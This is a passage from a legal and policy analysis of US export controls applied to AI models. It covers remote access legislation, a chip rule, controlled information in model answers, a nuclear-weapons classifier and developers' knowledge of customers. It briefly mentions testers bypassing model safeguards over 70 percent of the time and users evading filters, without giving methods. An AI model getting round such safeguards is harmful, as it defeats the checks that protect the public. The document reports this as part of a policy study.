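The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA. Representative Mike Lawler of New York led it through the House, which passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site. The version that passed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access by four elements:

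- a foreign person gains access to an item under US export jurisdiction;
- the access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service;
- the person is somewhere other than where the item is physically located;
- the Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The bill would add remote access to the activities the government may control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Both the foreign user and the company providing the access could break the resulting rules. The definition includes negligent access, although the bill keeps the existing standard of intent for criminal liability. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

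The definition seems broad enough to cover hosted models. Baker McKenzie gives software offered as a service as an example of what BIS could regulate, and weights on a server are an item that an API customer can access at least indirectly. The definition would also cover the student in Boston, a foreign person in a different place from the server in Virginia. But BIS would still have to write controls before the bill restricted any model, and because those controls require a finding of serious risk, many ordinary online services would probably stay outside them.

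The bill had not become law by early December 2026. After the House vote it went to the Senate Banking Committee, the last step recorded in PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, a page on another bill-tracking site. In June the bill's sponsor offered the same text as an addition to the annual defence bill, as he had in September 2025 (Lawler, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Negotiators released their version of the defence bill on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists three measures on chip exports in it: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The article does not mention the Remote Access Security Act, so it was probably not included.

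Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS needs more authority before it can regulate remote access. The bill's wording supports this. It inserts "or remote access" after "the release" in ECRA's statement of policy, which would be unnecessary if remote access were already a kind of release. But the wording of the EAR and BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence about current law, because one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot determine what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

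### Rented computing power and the November 2026 rule

While the bill waited in the Senate, BIS found a way to restrict one kind of remote use under its existing powers. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been renting them in data centres in other countries. Under the 2009 opinion, the rental itself was not an export. The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 instead regulates the supply of chips to those data centres. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the rule, describes the aim as aligning remote access with the existing controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.)

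The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced computing chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes mainland China and Hong Kong. The rule therefore also covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

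"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The threshold therefore works out at about 760 of these chips:

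989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is small by the standards of frontier training. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned control on model weights. They could perform 9 × 10^24 operations, enough to train the efficient 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, in just under a year. The chip threshold can also cover companies that rent chips to run finished models rather than train new ones.

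Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the rule counts chips in "linked data centers" together. These are facilities networked to share work and data as a single system. The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. An operator in Malaysia that bought chips to serve local banks and later wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer would need a licence for the change, even if someone else had imported the chips. The EAR's usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content does not apply here.

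Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to these companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Operators that need American chips to expand have a strong reason to comply, since losing access to new chips could harm them more than losing one customer. It is less clear whether their earlier rentals were legal. Wiley writes that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing such access. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments as "contestable".

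The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these functions do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, which could also train a language model. An operator that rents out whole machines may not see what its customers run on them, so it may have to rely on contracts, customers' statements and inferences from patterns of use.

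### Why the rule does not settle access to models

The rule works for rented chips because a chip must physically reach the data centre. That shipment is an ordinary export or re-export, and BIS has long been able to make a licence depend on an item's final use. BIS therefore did not have to decide that renting time on a chip is itself an export. Wiley concludes that the rule substantially narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not, on its face, entirely reverse it.

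When a customer in Toronto uses a model running in Virginia, there is no equivalent shipment. The chips and weights stay in the United States, and the customer receives only text. The rule therefore gives BIS no new power over that customer's access.

The rule could affect a developer that runs its model in a data centre abroad, because it covers indirect as well as direct access to computing power. If a Chinese company used a model so heavily that it occupied the equivalent of 760 H100s, BIS might argue that the data centre was providing the company with significant computing power. That argument would depend on the amount of computing, not on what the model could do, so a customer service chatbot with millions of users might exceed the threshold while a few prompts that uncover a serious flaw in banking software would fall far below it.

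BIS could extend the method to models hosted abroad by attaching conditions to chips. If it restored a control on weights, it could also license a developer to place weights in a foreign data centre on the condition that the developer serve only approved customers. For models hosted in the United States, BIS would need to rely on its contested reading of "release", on the separate rules that bar US persons from supporting certain weapons and military-intelligence work, or on new authority from Congress.

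## Controlled technical information in a model's answers

Even if access to a hosted model is not an export, the model's answers leave the developer's server. If an answer contains controlled technical information and goes to a foreign person, the developer may have exported that information without a licence. The requirement of a "release" is a serious obstacle to treating access as an export, but it poses little difficulty for answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, each output is an obvious release to the user who receives it.

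### Why it does not matter who wrote the answer

The ITAR define technical data mainly as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article, including blueprints, plans and instructions (eCFR text of 13 August 2026). Neither this definition nor the EAR's definition of technology mentions who or what produced the information. A drawing of a missile component therefore has the same legal status whether an engineer or a model produced it.

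Rozenshtein (2026) reads the EAR similarly in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but says only that the definition "arguably" covers model outputs, such as information necessary to develop or use controlled tools for cyberattacks. UK law also depends on what information conveys. 3PB, an English barristers' chambers, warned in October 2025 that a company's own AI tools can inadvertently produce material relevant to weapons.

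Both American definitions exclude much technical information. The ITAR exclude general engineering principles, basic marketing information about what a defence article does, and general descriptions of a system. Many technology entries on the Commerce list cover only information "required" for the listed item, which the EAR define as information peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. If such an entry covers machine tools above a certain accuracy, it controls the method for achieving that accuracy but not instructions for painting the casing. Most of a model's answers about aircraft or radar are too general to be controlled.

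A long conversation with a model can resemble consulting, which may raise a further problem. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, tells its staff that technical assistance can consist of instruction, training or consulting, and may involve a transfer of technical data. The ITAR also control "defence services", such as helping a foreign person design or repair a weapon. An American may need approval to provide one even if all the information is public. It is unclear whether a company provides a defence service when its model helps a foreign customer correct a design over twenty messages.

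### The Law Reform Institute's tests

The best public evidence that models give out controlled technical information comes from tests by the Law Reform Institute, an American legal policy group whose president is a former State Department lawyer. The institute described the tests in *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article online by December 2025. The institute and an ITAR expert, who had previously helped the State Department determine which items the ITAR covers, questioned publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons and related equipment on the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as technical data in at least one category.

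The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could have obtained similar answers. The institute expects a determined adversary to get far more, citing research in which professional testers bypassed models' defences more than 70 percent of the time.

The tests were a proof of concept. They did not measure how often models give such answers, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were accurate. The institute withheld the categories it tested to avoid giving readers a roadmap, which was sensible but makes the tests hard to repeat. An expert judged that the answers would probably be controlled, but the State Department has not ruled on them.

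The tests did not check whether the answers were accurate, which matters legally as well as practically. A design that does not work is arguably not "required" for making anything, so a developer could argue that a wrong answer is not technical data. This defence would be risky because a flawed design can still contain correct, controlled details. The tests therefore show that the legal problem is real, but they provide little evidence of how much an adversary would gain.

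### Who exports an answer

When an engineer emails a drawing abroad, the exporter is the engineer or the employer. The exporter of a model's answer is harder to identify, because the user requests the answer, the model generates it, and no employee of the developer sees it before it is sent.

Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of the item. BIS, then called BXA, adopted rules to ensure that some party is clearly responsible for every transaction, and noted that the exporter had generally been the seller. The Law Reform Institute concludes that when a developer runs its own closed model, the developer is the most defensible choice of exporter. It decides whom to serve and which safeguards to use, and a user abroad is the recipient. The ITAR do not define "exporter", but the institute thinks they assume the exporter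 has the same kind of control.

The best counter-argument comes from BIS's opinions on cloud computing. In 2009 a company asked whether cloud providers are exporters of data that customers produce with rented computing power. According to DeButts (2014), BIS's position is that the provider is not the exporter when the user initiates the transfer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) explains that this is because the provider does not receive the primary benefit of the transaction, so only the user could be the exporter. A developer could likewise argue that its customers are the exporters, because they choose the question and use the answer.

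But BIS explained in 2014 that those opinions assumed the provider sent the user no controlled technology of its own. National Law Review concludes that a deemed export may occur if a cloud service also provides technical data or assistance to a foreign user. Unlike ordinary cloud storage, which returns what the customer put in, a model can give customers technical information they never had.

It is therefore reasonable to divide responsibility according to who supplied the information. If an American manufacturer uploads its own controlled drawing and asks a model to convert the units, the manufacturer supplied the technology, and the cloud opinions fit fairly well. If a customer abroad asks how to make the part and the model supplies the method, the opinions fit badly. If the model gives the same method to an engineer in Ohio who is a US citizen, no export occurs unless the engineer sends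 it to a foreign person, which would make the engineer the exporter.

The institute limits its conclusion to closed models whose developer also deploys them. This leaves open the case of the many businesses that build their own products on a developer's API and choose their own customers. If both companies are American, the business may know who receives an answer, while the developer controls what the model will output, so either could plausibly be the exporter.

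A developer that counts as the exporter is strictly liable under civil law for an unauthorised export, whatever its intentions, as it would be for a sanctions violation. The institute concludes that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, does not automatically relieve the developer of liability. In a civil case, the developer could still contest whether it was the exporter, because strict liability does not settle that question. For criminal liability, prosecutors must prove a wilful violation.

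### Published facts and new combinations

A developer's broadest defence is that models learn largely from public material and mostly repeat it. If a model explains a method from a freely available textbook, the exclusions for published information normally apply, even if the method is useful for weapons. This defence probably covers most technical answers.

The institute gives three reasons why the defence can fail. One is that a model can combine scattered facts into a new procedure, or work out something that none of its sources contained. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) make the same point about biology in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, arguing that a model trained only on public data can still generate new controlled information.

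The exclusion for published information probably does not cover a value that a model calculates for the first time, because nobody has published it. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers an answer that arranges published facts in a useful order. US secrecy rules expressly let the government classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new, but the EAR and ITAR exclusions contain no such provision. A developer could argue that every fact in the answer is already public, and the government could reply that nobody had published the working procedure.

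The EAR and the ITAR also differ in what they count as published. The EAR accept a post on a public website, whereas the ITAR list specific channels, such as bookshops, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. The text in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*, checked in February 2026, does not mention the internet. It includes unlimited public release in any form, but only after the responsible government department approves it. Export Law Blog reports that the State Department once relied on the lack of any mention of the internet to deny that online pictures were in the public domain. The blog ridicules this position, partly because the list includes material available at libraries. Still, a model trained on web pages could repeat information that counts as published under the EAR but not under the ITAR.

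The institute's remaining reason is that answering one customer does not publish the answer, even if millions of people have access to the model. The EAR therefore create the same odd incentive as they do for model weights, because a new answer may need a licence if it goes privately to one engineer abroad, but generally does not once someone has posted it on an open website.

### Three unsatisfactory options

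The Law Reform Institute describes a trilemma for developers. They cannot reliably decide, answer by answer, what the law controls. They cannot block every technical field on the control lists without making the model much less useful. They also cannot ignore the rules, because they may be liable for what the model releases.

Classifying each answer is difficult because expert analysis of a single item can take hours. The result also depends on facts the model cannot reliably establish, such as the recipient's nationality and whether anyone has already published the information.

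AI could make classification cheaper. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, by the think tank IAPS, describes a small 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.8 classified items under the EAR with access to the regulations. The model combined different parts of the rules, converted units correctly and identified an AI chip board from a photograph alone. It also sometimes relied on hints in the question, such as figures that matched a threshold on the control list. IAPS found the results promising but called for more realistic tests. It considers no errors acceptable, and notes that checking a classification takes a person as much effort as making one. Using the model would therefore save no labour if a person had to check every answer, and such checks would be impossible for a service that answers millions of questions a day.

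A government official deciding on a licence needs the correct classification, but a developer deciding whether to answer has an easier task because it can refuse when in doubt. Such refusals leave some legitimate users without help. Applied to every technical field on the control lists, they would affect a huge number of users, since the lists include much of aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing. The institute adds that customers could turn to Chinese models instead. Over-refusal does much less harm within a narrow subject that few people have a legitimate reason to discuss in detail. The trilemma is therefore a convincing argument against trying to comply perfectly in every field, but it does not rule out strict limits in a few.

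### The lack of guidance and its effect on safety testing

Neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on model answers when the institute described its tests, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign of such guidance or of a penalty against a developer over an answer. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did not settle the matter. Harvard Law Review notes that the order named two models but did not mention individual outputs or the controlled items they might help someone make. The essay adds that answers a model has not yet given are at most "potential access", which BIS has said is not a release. A theory based on answers is therefore a stronger argument for requiring a licence for particular information than for cutting off a whole model.

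The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule covers chips and remote computing but does not mention model answers. That month, Powers (2026) reported in *Mind the Gap*, written for the think tank CSIS, that Commerce was emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. This puts companies that want to know what the rules require in a difficult position.

The uncertainty also affects developers' tests of what their models can do, including whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the best specialists are foreign, and Bloomfield and colleagues explain that showing them the test prompts, the model's answers or the resulting report can be a deemed export. A licence can take a month or more, while companies often try to finish testing within weeks. A developer may then exclude foreign experts, delay the model or risk a violation.

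The EAR allow some of this work without a licence, because certain biological technology can be sent freely to members of the Australia Group, 43 participants that coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR are stricter, and even their exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia exclude controlled information on biological agents. However, the agencies that administer the EAR and the ITAR can both approve repeated transfers to named people over several years. A company can also use a technology control plan to manage foreign employees' access to models that do not yet have their final safeguards.

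In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations that would let companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues favour narrow exceptions for approved organisations, with screened staff, retained records and audits. They also argue that possible liability for answers that contain controlled information gives developers a useful reason to test carefully. That incentive only works if the testing is legal, so an exception would strengthen the controls.

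### Nuclear information

A separate, older law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, restricts nuclear weapons information. Its category of "Restricted Data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. The government has applied this restriction to information that private people worked out on their own. The act is therefore the closest existing precedent for restricting information that a model might derive from public sources.

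In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. A judge issued a preliminary injunction, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The case has limited value as a precedent because no appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress an article compiled this way.

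A case about a model's answers could raise the same issue. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce using a language model as a tool. They also argue that restricting API access to a model would be a prior restraint, an official restriction on speech before it takes place, which American courts rarely allow. Their argument is a bigger problem for a government order that blocks answers than for a developer's own decision to refuse a question, because the First Amendment restricts the government and not private companies.

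The Energy Department's rules in 10 CFR Part 810 control unclassified nuclear technology and assistance to foreign nuclear programmes, including civil work such as reactor design and more sensitive work such as enrichment. The department has given general permission for many activities in a list of countries, and other activities need specific authorisation. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* notes that the rules have their own exclusions for certain public information.

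Anthropic has built a safeguard for this field with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons. A company has trouble doing this alone because it lacks the secret knowledge needed to recognise the most dangerous answers. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the sensitivity of the information makes the risks hard for a private company to evaluate.

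After a year of testing Anthropic's models, the NNSA produced a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates such conversations from harmless ones, such as those about nuclear medicine. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the company validated the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations to protect users' privacy. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly.

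The classifier identified 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. Its overall accuracy was 96 percent. If these figures come from the same test, every error was a missed weapons query, which makes it possible to estimate how many of the prompts were about weapons:

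(100 − 96) ÷ (100 − 94.8) ≈ 0.77

About three quarters of the 300 prompts were therefore dangerous, leaving roughly 70 harmless ones. The absence of false alarms on so few prompts is encouraging but cannot rule out occasional ones in real use, where nearly all conversations are harmless. Anthropic wrote in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it had already deployed the classifier and that early data suggested it worked well on real conversations. It also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

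The classifier screens for signs of weapons development, not for whether the law controls an answer. A foreign company's detailed question about a civil reactor could fall under Part 810 without resembling a weapons project. A harmless-looking exchange about a weapon could also involve Restricted Data that neither the user nor Anthropic recognises. The classifier greatly reduces the most serious risk, but a developer could not use it to prove compliance with nuclear export law.

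### Stricter duties for fewer subjects

The Law Reform Institute proposes that the government concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and accept more flexible compliance for the rest. It believes developers can't meet a zero-failure standard, because users can get around filters. It also wants agencies to consider what foreign models already provide and to reward developers that build strong internal controls.

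The nuclear classifier supports the first part of this plan. The government supplied the expertise, the developer did the engineering, and the subject was narrow enough to test. The same method could work for some biological and chemical weapons and perhaps a few military technologies. It would work less well for fields such as semiconductor manufacturing, where a controlled question can look identical to a routine commercial one. The agencies would also have to tell developers what to block without publishing a guide to the most valuable information, so part of any standard would probably have to stay confidential.

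Foreign availability is a reasonable consideration, but it is hard to measure. The EAR already let BIS remove or change a control when comparable items are available abroad, but only one item at a time. A single model covers many subjects, and a foreign one may answer well on machine tools and badly on missiles. Officials would need to compare models subject by subject, using tests that could themselves produce controlled information. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing after the June 2026 order, argue more broadly that American export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Even if they are right, an American developer can still avoid being the first to provide a particular dangerous capability.

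The availability of foreign models should matter most for ordinary dual-use information, where a refusal by an American model mainly sends the customer elsewhere. It should matter much less for weapons of mass destruction, because a more accurate American answer can still do harm when a foreign model already gives a partly correct one, and because a user can check one answer against the other.

The proposal would also need a legal form, since developers would otherwise still face strict liability. The agencies could create a safe harbour, a rule protecting developers that meet set conditions. A developer might have to run an approved classifier on the listed subjects, test it regularly, keep records and report serious failures. In return, the agencies would not penalise it for an isolated answer that the classifier missed. The protection would have to end if the developer knew that a particular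 customer was working on a weapon and kept helping.

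## Weapons end uses and what the developer knows

Most of a model's answers contain nothing on a control list, but a developer can still break export law by providing them. Part 744 of the EAR restricts ordinary items, and some services, because of what they are for or who will use them. For a frontier developer, the main issues are whether running a model for a customer is a restricted service and what the developer knew about that customer.

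### Restricted purposes and users

CustomsMobile's *Control Policy*, a copy of Part 744 checked in July 2026, has separate sections on nuclear weapons, on rockets and drones, and on chemical and biological weapons. Each requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary one, if the exporter knows it is for a restricted purpose. The nuclear section exempts a list of close allies, while the chemical and biological section applies worldwide. The rocket section mainly covers systems with a range of at least 300 kilometres in certain countries, including China. It also requires a licence if the exporter knows the item is for a rocket in one of those countries but cannot determine the rocket's range.

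Two other sections concern armed forces. Section 744.21 covers military users in several countries. For Russia it applies to all items subject to the EAR, but for China only to specified items. Section 744.22 covers military intelligence, such as an army's reconnaissance service, and applies to all items subject to the EAR. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce cited Section 744.22 in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

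The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people. A committee of several government departments adds a name when specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the party threatens US security or foreign policy interests. Each entry sets out which items need a licence, often everything subject to the EAR, and how BIS will treat applications, often with a presumption of denial. The licence requirement applies regardless of what the exporter knows about the purpose. If an entry covers everything subject to the EAR, even ordinary American office supplies need a licence.

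Unlike OFAC's main sanctions list, the Entity List restricts the supply of items, not all dealings. If access to a hosted model is not an export, a listed institute's subscription does not by itself violate those restrictions, but a model's answer could violate them if it gives the institute unpublished technology subject to the EAR.

In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule, similar to OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, that extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. So in early December 2026 a subsidiary was not automatically subject to its parent's listing.

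### When advice or a hosted service counts as support

Section 744.6 is the most important of these rules for a hosted model because it restricts what US persons do, even if they export nothing. US persons, including American developers, may not "support" certain activities without a licence. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (text of 13 August 2026) defines support to include "Performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" those activities.

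| Activity or user | Where the ban applies | Treatment of licence applications |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Everywhere except a list of exempt countries | Denied if the support would make a material contribution |
| Missiles | Listed countries, including China | Same |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Worldwide | Same |
| Whole plants for certain chemical-weapon ingredients | Outside the Australia Group | Same |
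| Military intelligence | China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, and countries in two groups for terrorism and embargoes | Presumption of denial |

A subscription to a hosted model is a contract for a service, so this wording most naturally covers it. Technical advice is also a service, whether an engineer or a model provides it. The regulation's examples are mostly commercial activities such as buying, storing, financing and freight forwarding, but it introduces them with "including, but not limited to", which makes it hard to argue that they exclude technical help.

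The weapons ban covers help drawn from public sources, because the section expressly exempts published information only from its separate restrictions on advanced chipmaking.

The topic of the conversation matters less when the customer is a military-intelligence organisation. The definition of "support" covers services that may benefit the end user, so even translating the unit's canteen menu could count. For a missile institute, the service has to assist or benefit missile work, so translating the menu probably would not count. This ban does not cover ordinary armed forces unless their work falls into one of the categories in the table. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End Use and End User Controls* (2021) added military intelligence to the section. BIS's *End Use and End User Based Export Controls* (2024) proposed adding other military users and clarifying "support", but the August 2026 text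 does not contain the proposed extension.

Section 744.6 does not apply where another agency already requires a licence for the same activity. For instance, if a model's help with a missile design counts as a defence service under the ITAR, the developer needs the State Department's approval instead of a BIS licence.

### The May 2025 statements

On the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS explained how Part 744 could apply to training AI models. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) determined that access to advanced chips for training could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It named three activities that might require a licence:

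- exporting chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies headquartered in those countries;
- transferring chips already abroad to such a use;
- providing support or a service, as a US person, that may assist such training.

The third item could affect software companies and lenders as well as chip sellers. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* gives data centres and financial institutions as examples of American companies whose support concerned BIS.

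The statement is unclear about what a company has to know. Its introduction requires knowledge that the finished model will be used for weapons or military intelligence, but the descriptions of the three activities mention only training a model for a company from one of the countries. Under the descriptions alone, an American developer might need a licence to sell a coding assistant to a Chinese laboratory that was training a shopping model. The introduction is the better guide because section 744.6 requires a link to a restricted use or user, and a policy statement cannot remove that requirement.

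BIS may nevertheless try to prove knowledge with general evidence. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) warns that the guidance, although not a regulation, gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interprets the guidance as preparation for cases based on what a company must have thought likely. A general warning about China would be weak evidence of knowledge in a case about a shopping model, but much stronger if the customer also had contracts with a military-intelligence agency.

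BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) notes that this could punish companies that lacked the required knowledge. BIS can use the list this way because the committee judges future risk as well as past conduct. That flexibility also appeals to people who want to list companies for distillation.

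A companion document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists the red flags, which are signs that a buyer may be hiding the real user or purpose. Examples include a customer that will not identify the final user and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the chips. Exporters should also look more closely at data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 10 megawatts could supply about 7,000 of them. Companies that skip such checks may face higher penalties if a violation occurs, according to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded*.

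As of early December 2026, BIS did not appear to have withdrawn either document. In May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in the arms-embargoed countries. The November 2026 rule requires a licence whether or not anyone suspects a weapons purpose, so the 2025 statement now matters less for large data centres. The rule's threshold of about 760 H100s corresponds to only about one megawatt. The 2025 statement still matters for smaller quantities of computing power and for services by US persons. Even if BIS withdrew it, the prohibitions in Part 744 would remain.

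### How the EAR define knowledge

The EAR treat awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge but don't set a percentage for it. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it has or wilfully avoids facts it could have learned.

Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is part of the EAR, an exporter with no red flags can generally accept what the customer says about an item's purpose. Once a red flag appears, the exporter has to look into it and should not go ahead until it has a satisfactory explanation or a licence. The guidance also warns companies against blocking information that would normally reach them, and notes that an employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

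For services, the definition of support lowers the standard further. A developer meets it by knowing that the service "may assist" missile development, even if it does not think it highly probable that its model will improve a missile. Read literally, this could cover almost any engineering help to anyone, so in practice the government would need facts connecting the customer to a weapons project.

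### An account flagged three times

Suppose a customer of an American developer gives an address in Singapore but registers with an email address from a research institute in China. The institute is on the Entity List for missile work, and its entry covers all items subject to the EAR. Over two months, a classifier flags the account for three questions, first about heat shields, then about drifting gyroscopes, and finally about correcting both problems in a vehicle with a range of 600 kilometres. The system records each alert, but the company does nothing and the account stays open.

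The first flag proves little. Imagine that the developer has a million accounts, ten of which belong to people working on missiles. If the classifier flags nine of those ten and one in a thousand of the others, it will flag about 1,009 accounts, and fewer than 1 percent will belong to missile workers:

9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

More flags on the same account add less than they seem to, because an aerospace student may ask many similar questions.

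The email domain changes the calculation. Suppose the institute's staff hold 50 of the accounts, including five of the ten that belong to missile workers. The classifier flags all five, along with a tenth of the other 45, since people at an aerospace institute ask about rockets more often than the general public. About half of the flagged accounts at the institute then belong to missile workers:

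5 ÷ (5 + 4.5) ≈ 53%

The mention of a 600-kilometre range raises the probability further. These figures are invented, but they show why the government would rely on the alerts and the email domain together, since neither is convincing alone.

The company could have broken two rules. The first is the Entity List licence requirement, which applied if any answer gave the institute unpublished technology subject to the EAR. The alerts would not affect civil liability under this rule, but the company could still argue that the customer was acting privately and not for the institute. The second is section 744.6, under which the government would have to prove knowledge but could rely on answers made up entirely of public information. The alerts and the registration record would be the government's best evidence.

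The strength of that evidence depends on what happened inside the company. If an analyst read the third alert, noticed the domain and closed the case without asking questions, the government has a good argument that the company consciously disregarded the facts. If nobody opened the alerts, the company can argue that no person knew about them. The government would reply that the company built the system to find such accounts and then ignored the results. It is uncertain whether an unread alert is itself corporate knowledge, but persistently failing to read them looks like wilful avoidance.

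A company would be in a much better position if it promptly suspended the account after the third alert, checked the domain against the Entity List and asked the customer about the project. Section 744.6 would not make the company's earlier answers unlawful if it had no knowledge when it gave them. If the customer turned out to be a visiting student using a borrowed email account, a record of the inquiry would help the company show why it had restored access.

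### Whether the law rewards not looking

A competitor might give the same answers to the same customer but have no classifier and never check email domains. Without alerts, the government has less evidence that this company knew about the missile work, so the law may treat the less careful company better.

The rule on wilful avoidance only partly answers this. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately acting to avoid learning it. A developer would fit that description well if it turned off its missile classifier after a run of worrying alerts, or told its staff to stop comparing email domains with the Entity List. A developer that never built a classifier, perhaps because it was small or had other priorities, would fit it much less well. The EAR's definition of knowledge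 differs from the Court's test but also depends on avoidance. The EAR do not generally require a company to search its customers' conversations for weapons work.

A developer that avoids looking into its customers can still face civil liability for sending controlled technology to a listed institute. Companies also come across warning signs in invoices, sales calls and requests for technical support. BIS can also send a company an is-informed notice, after which the company can no longer plead ignorance. Under section 744.6, BIS can give this notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such notices fairly regularly for chip exports to China.

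The law leaves a gap for services based on public information, because liability there depends on knowledge and the developer may never receive a warning. It is more effective against companies that stop looking for misuse than against those that never start. An incomplete monitoring system is also legally risky, because a developer that collects thousands of alerts without enough staff to review them creates evidence against itself and prevents little misuse.

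A direct duty to check customers would be better than a broader definition of knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed such a duty for chips in November 2026, requiring exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on customers' indirect owners. No equivalent rule covers hosted models. Such a rule could require developers to check account details against the Entity List and have a person review repeated weapons alerts within a set time. This would remove much of the advantage developers gain from not looking, without requiring staff to read every conversation.

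## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter barring foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down worldwide the same day, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Its legal grounds included the military-intelligence rule in Part 744, but its immediate concern was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

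### The launch and the shutdown

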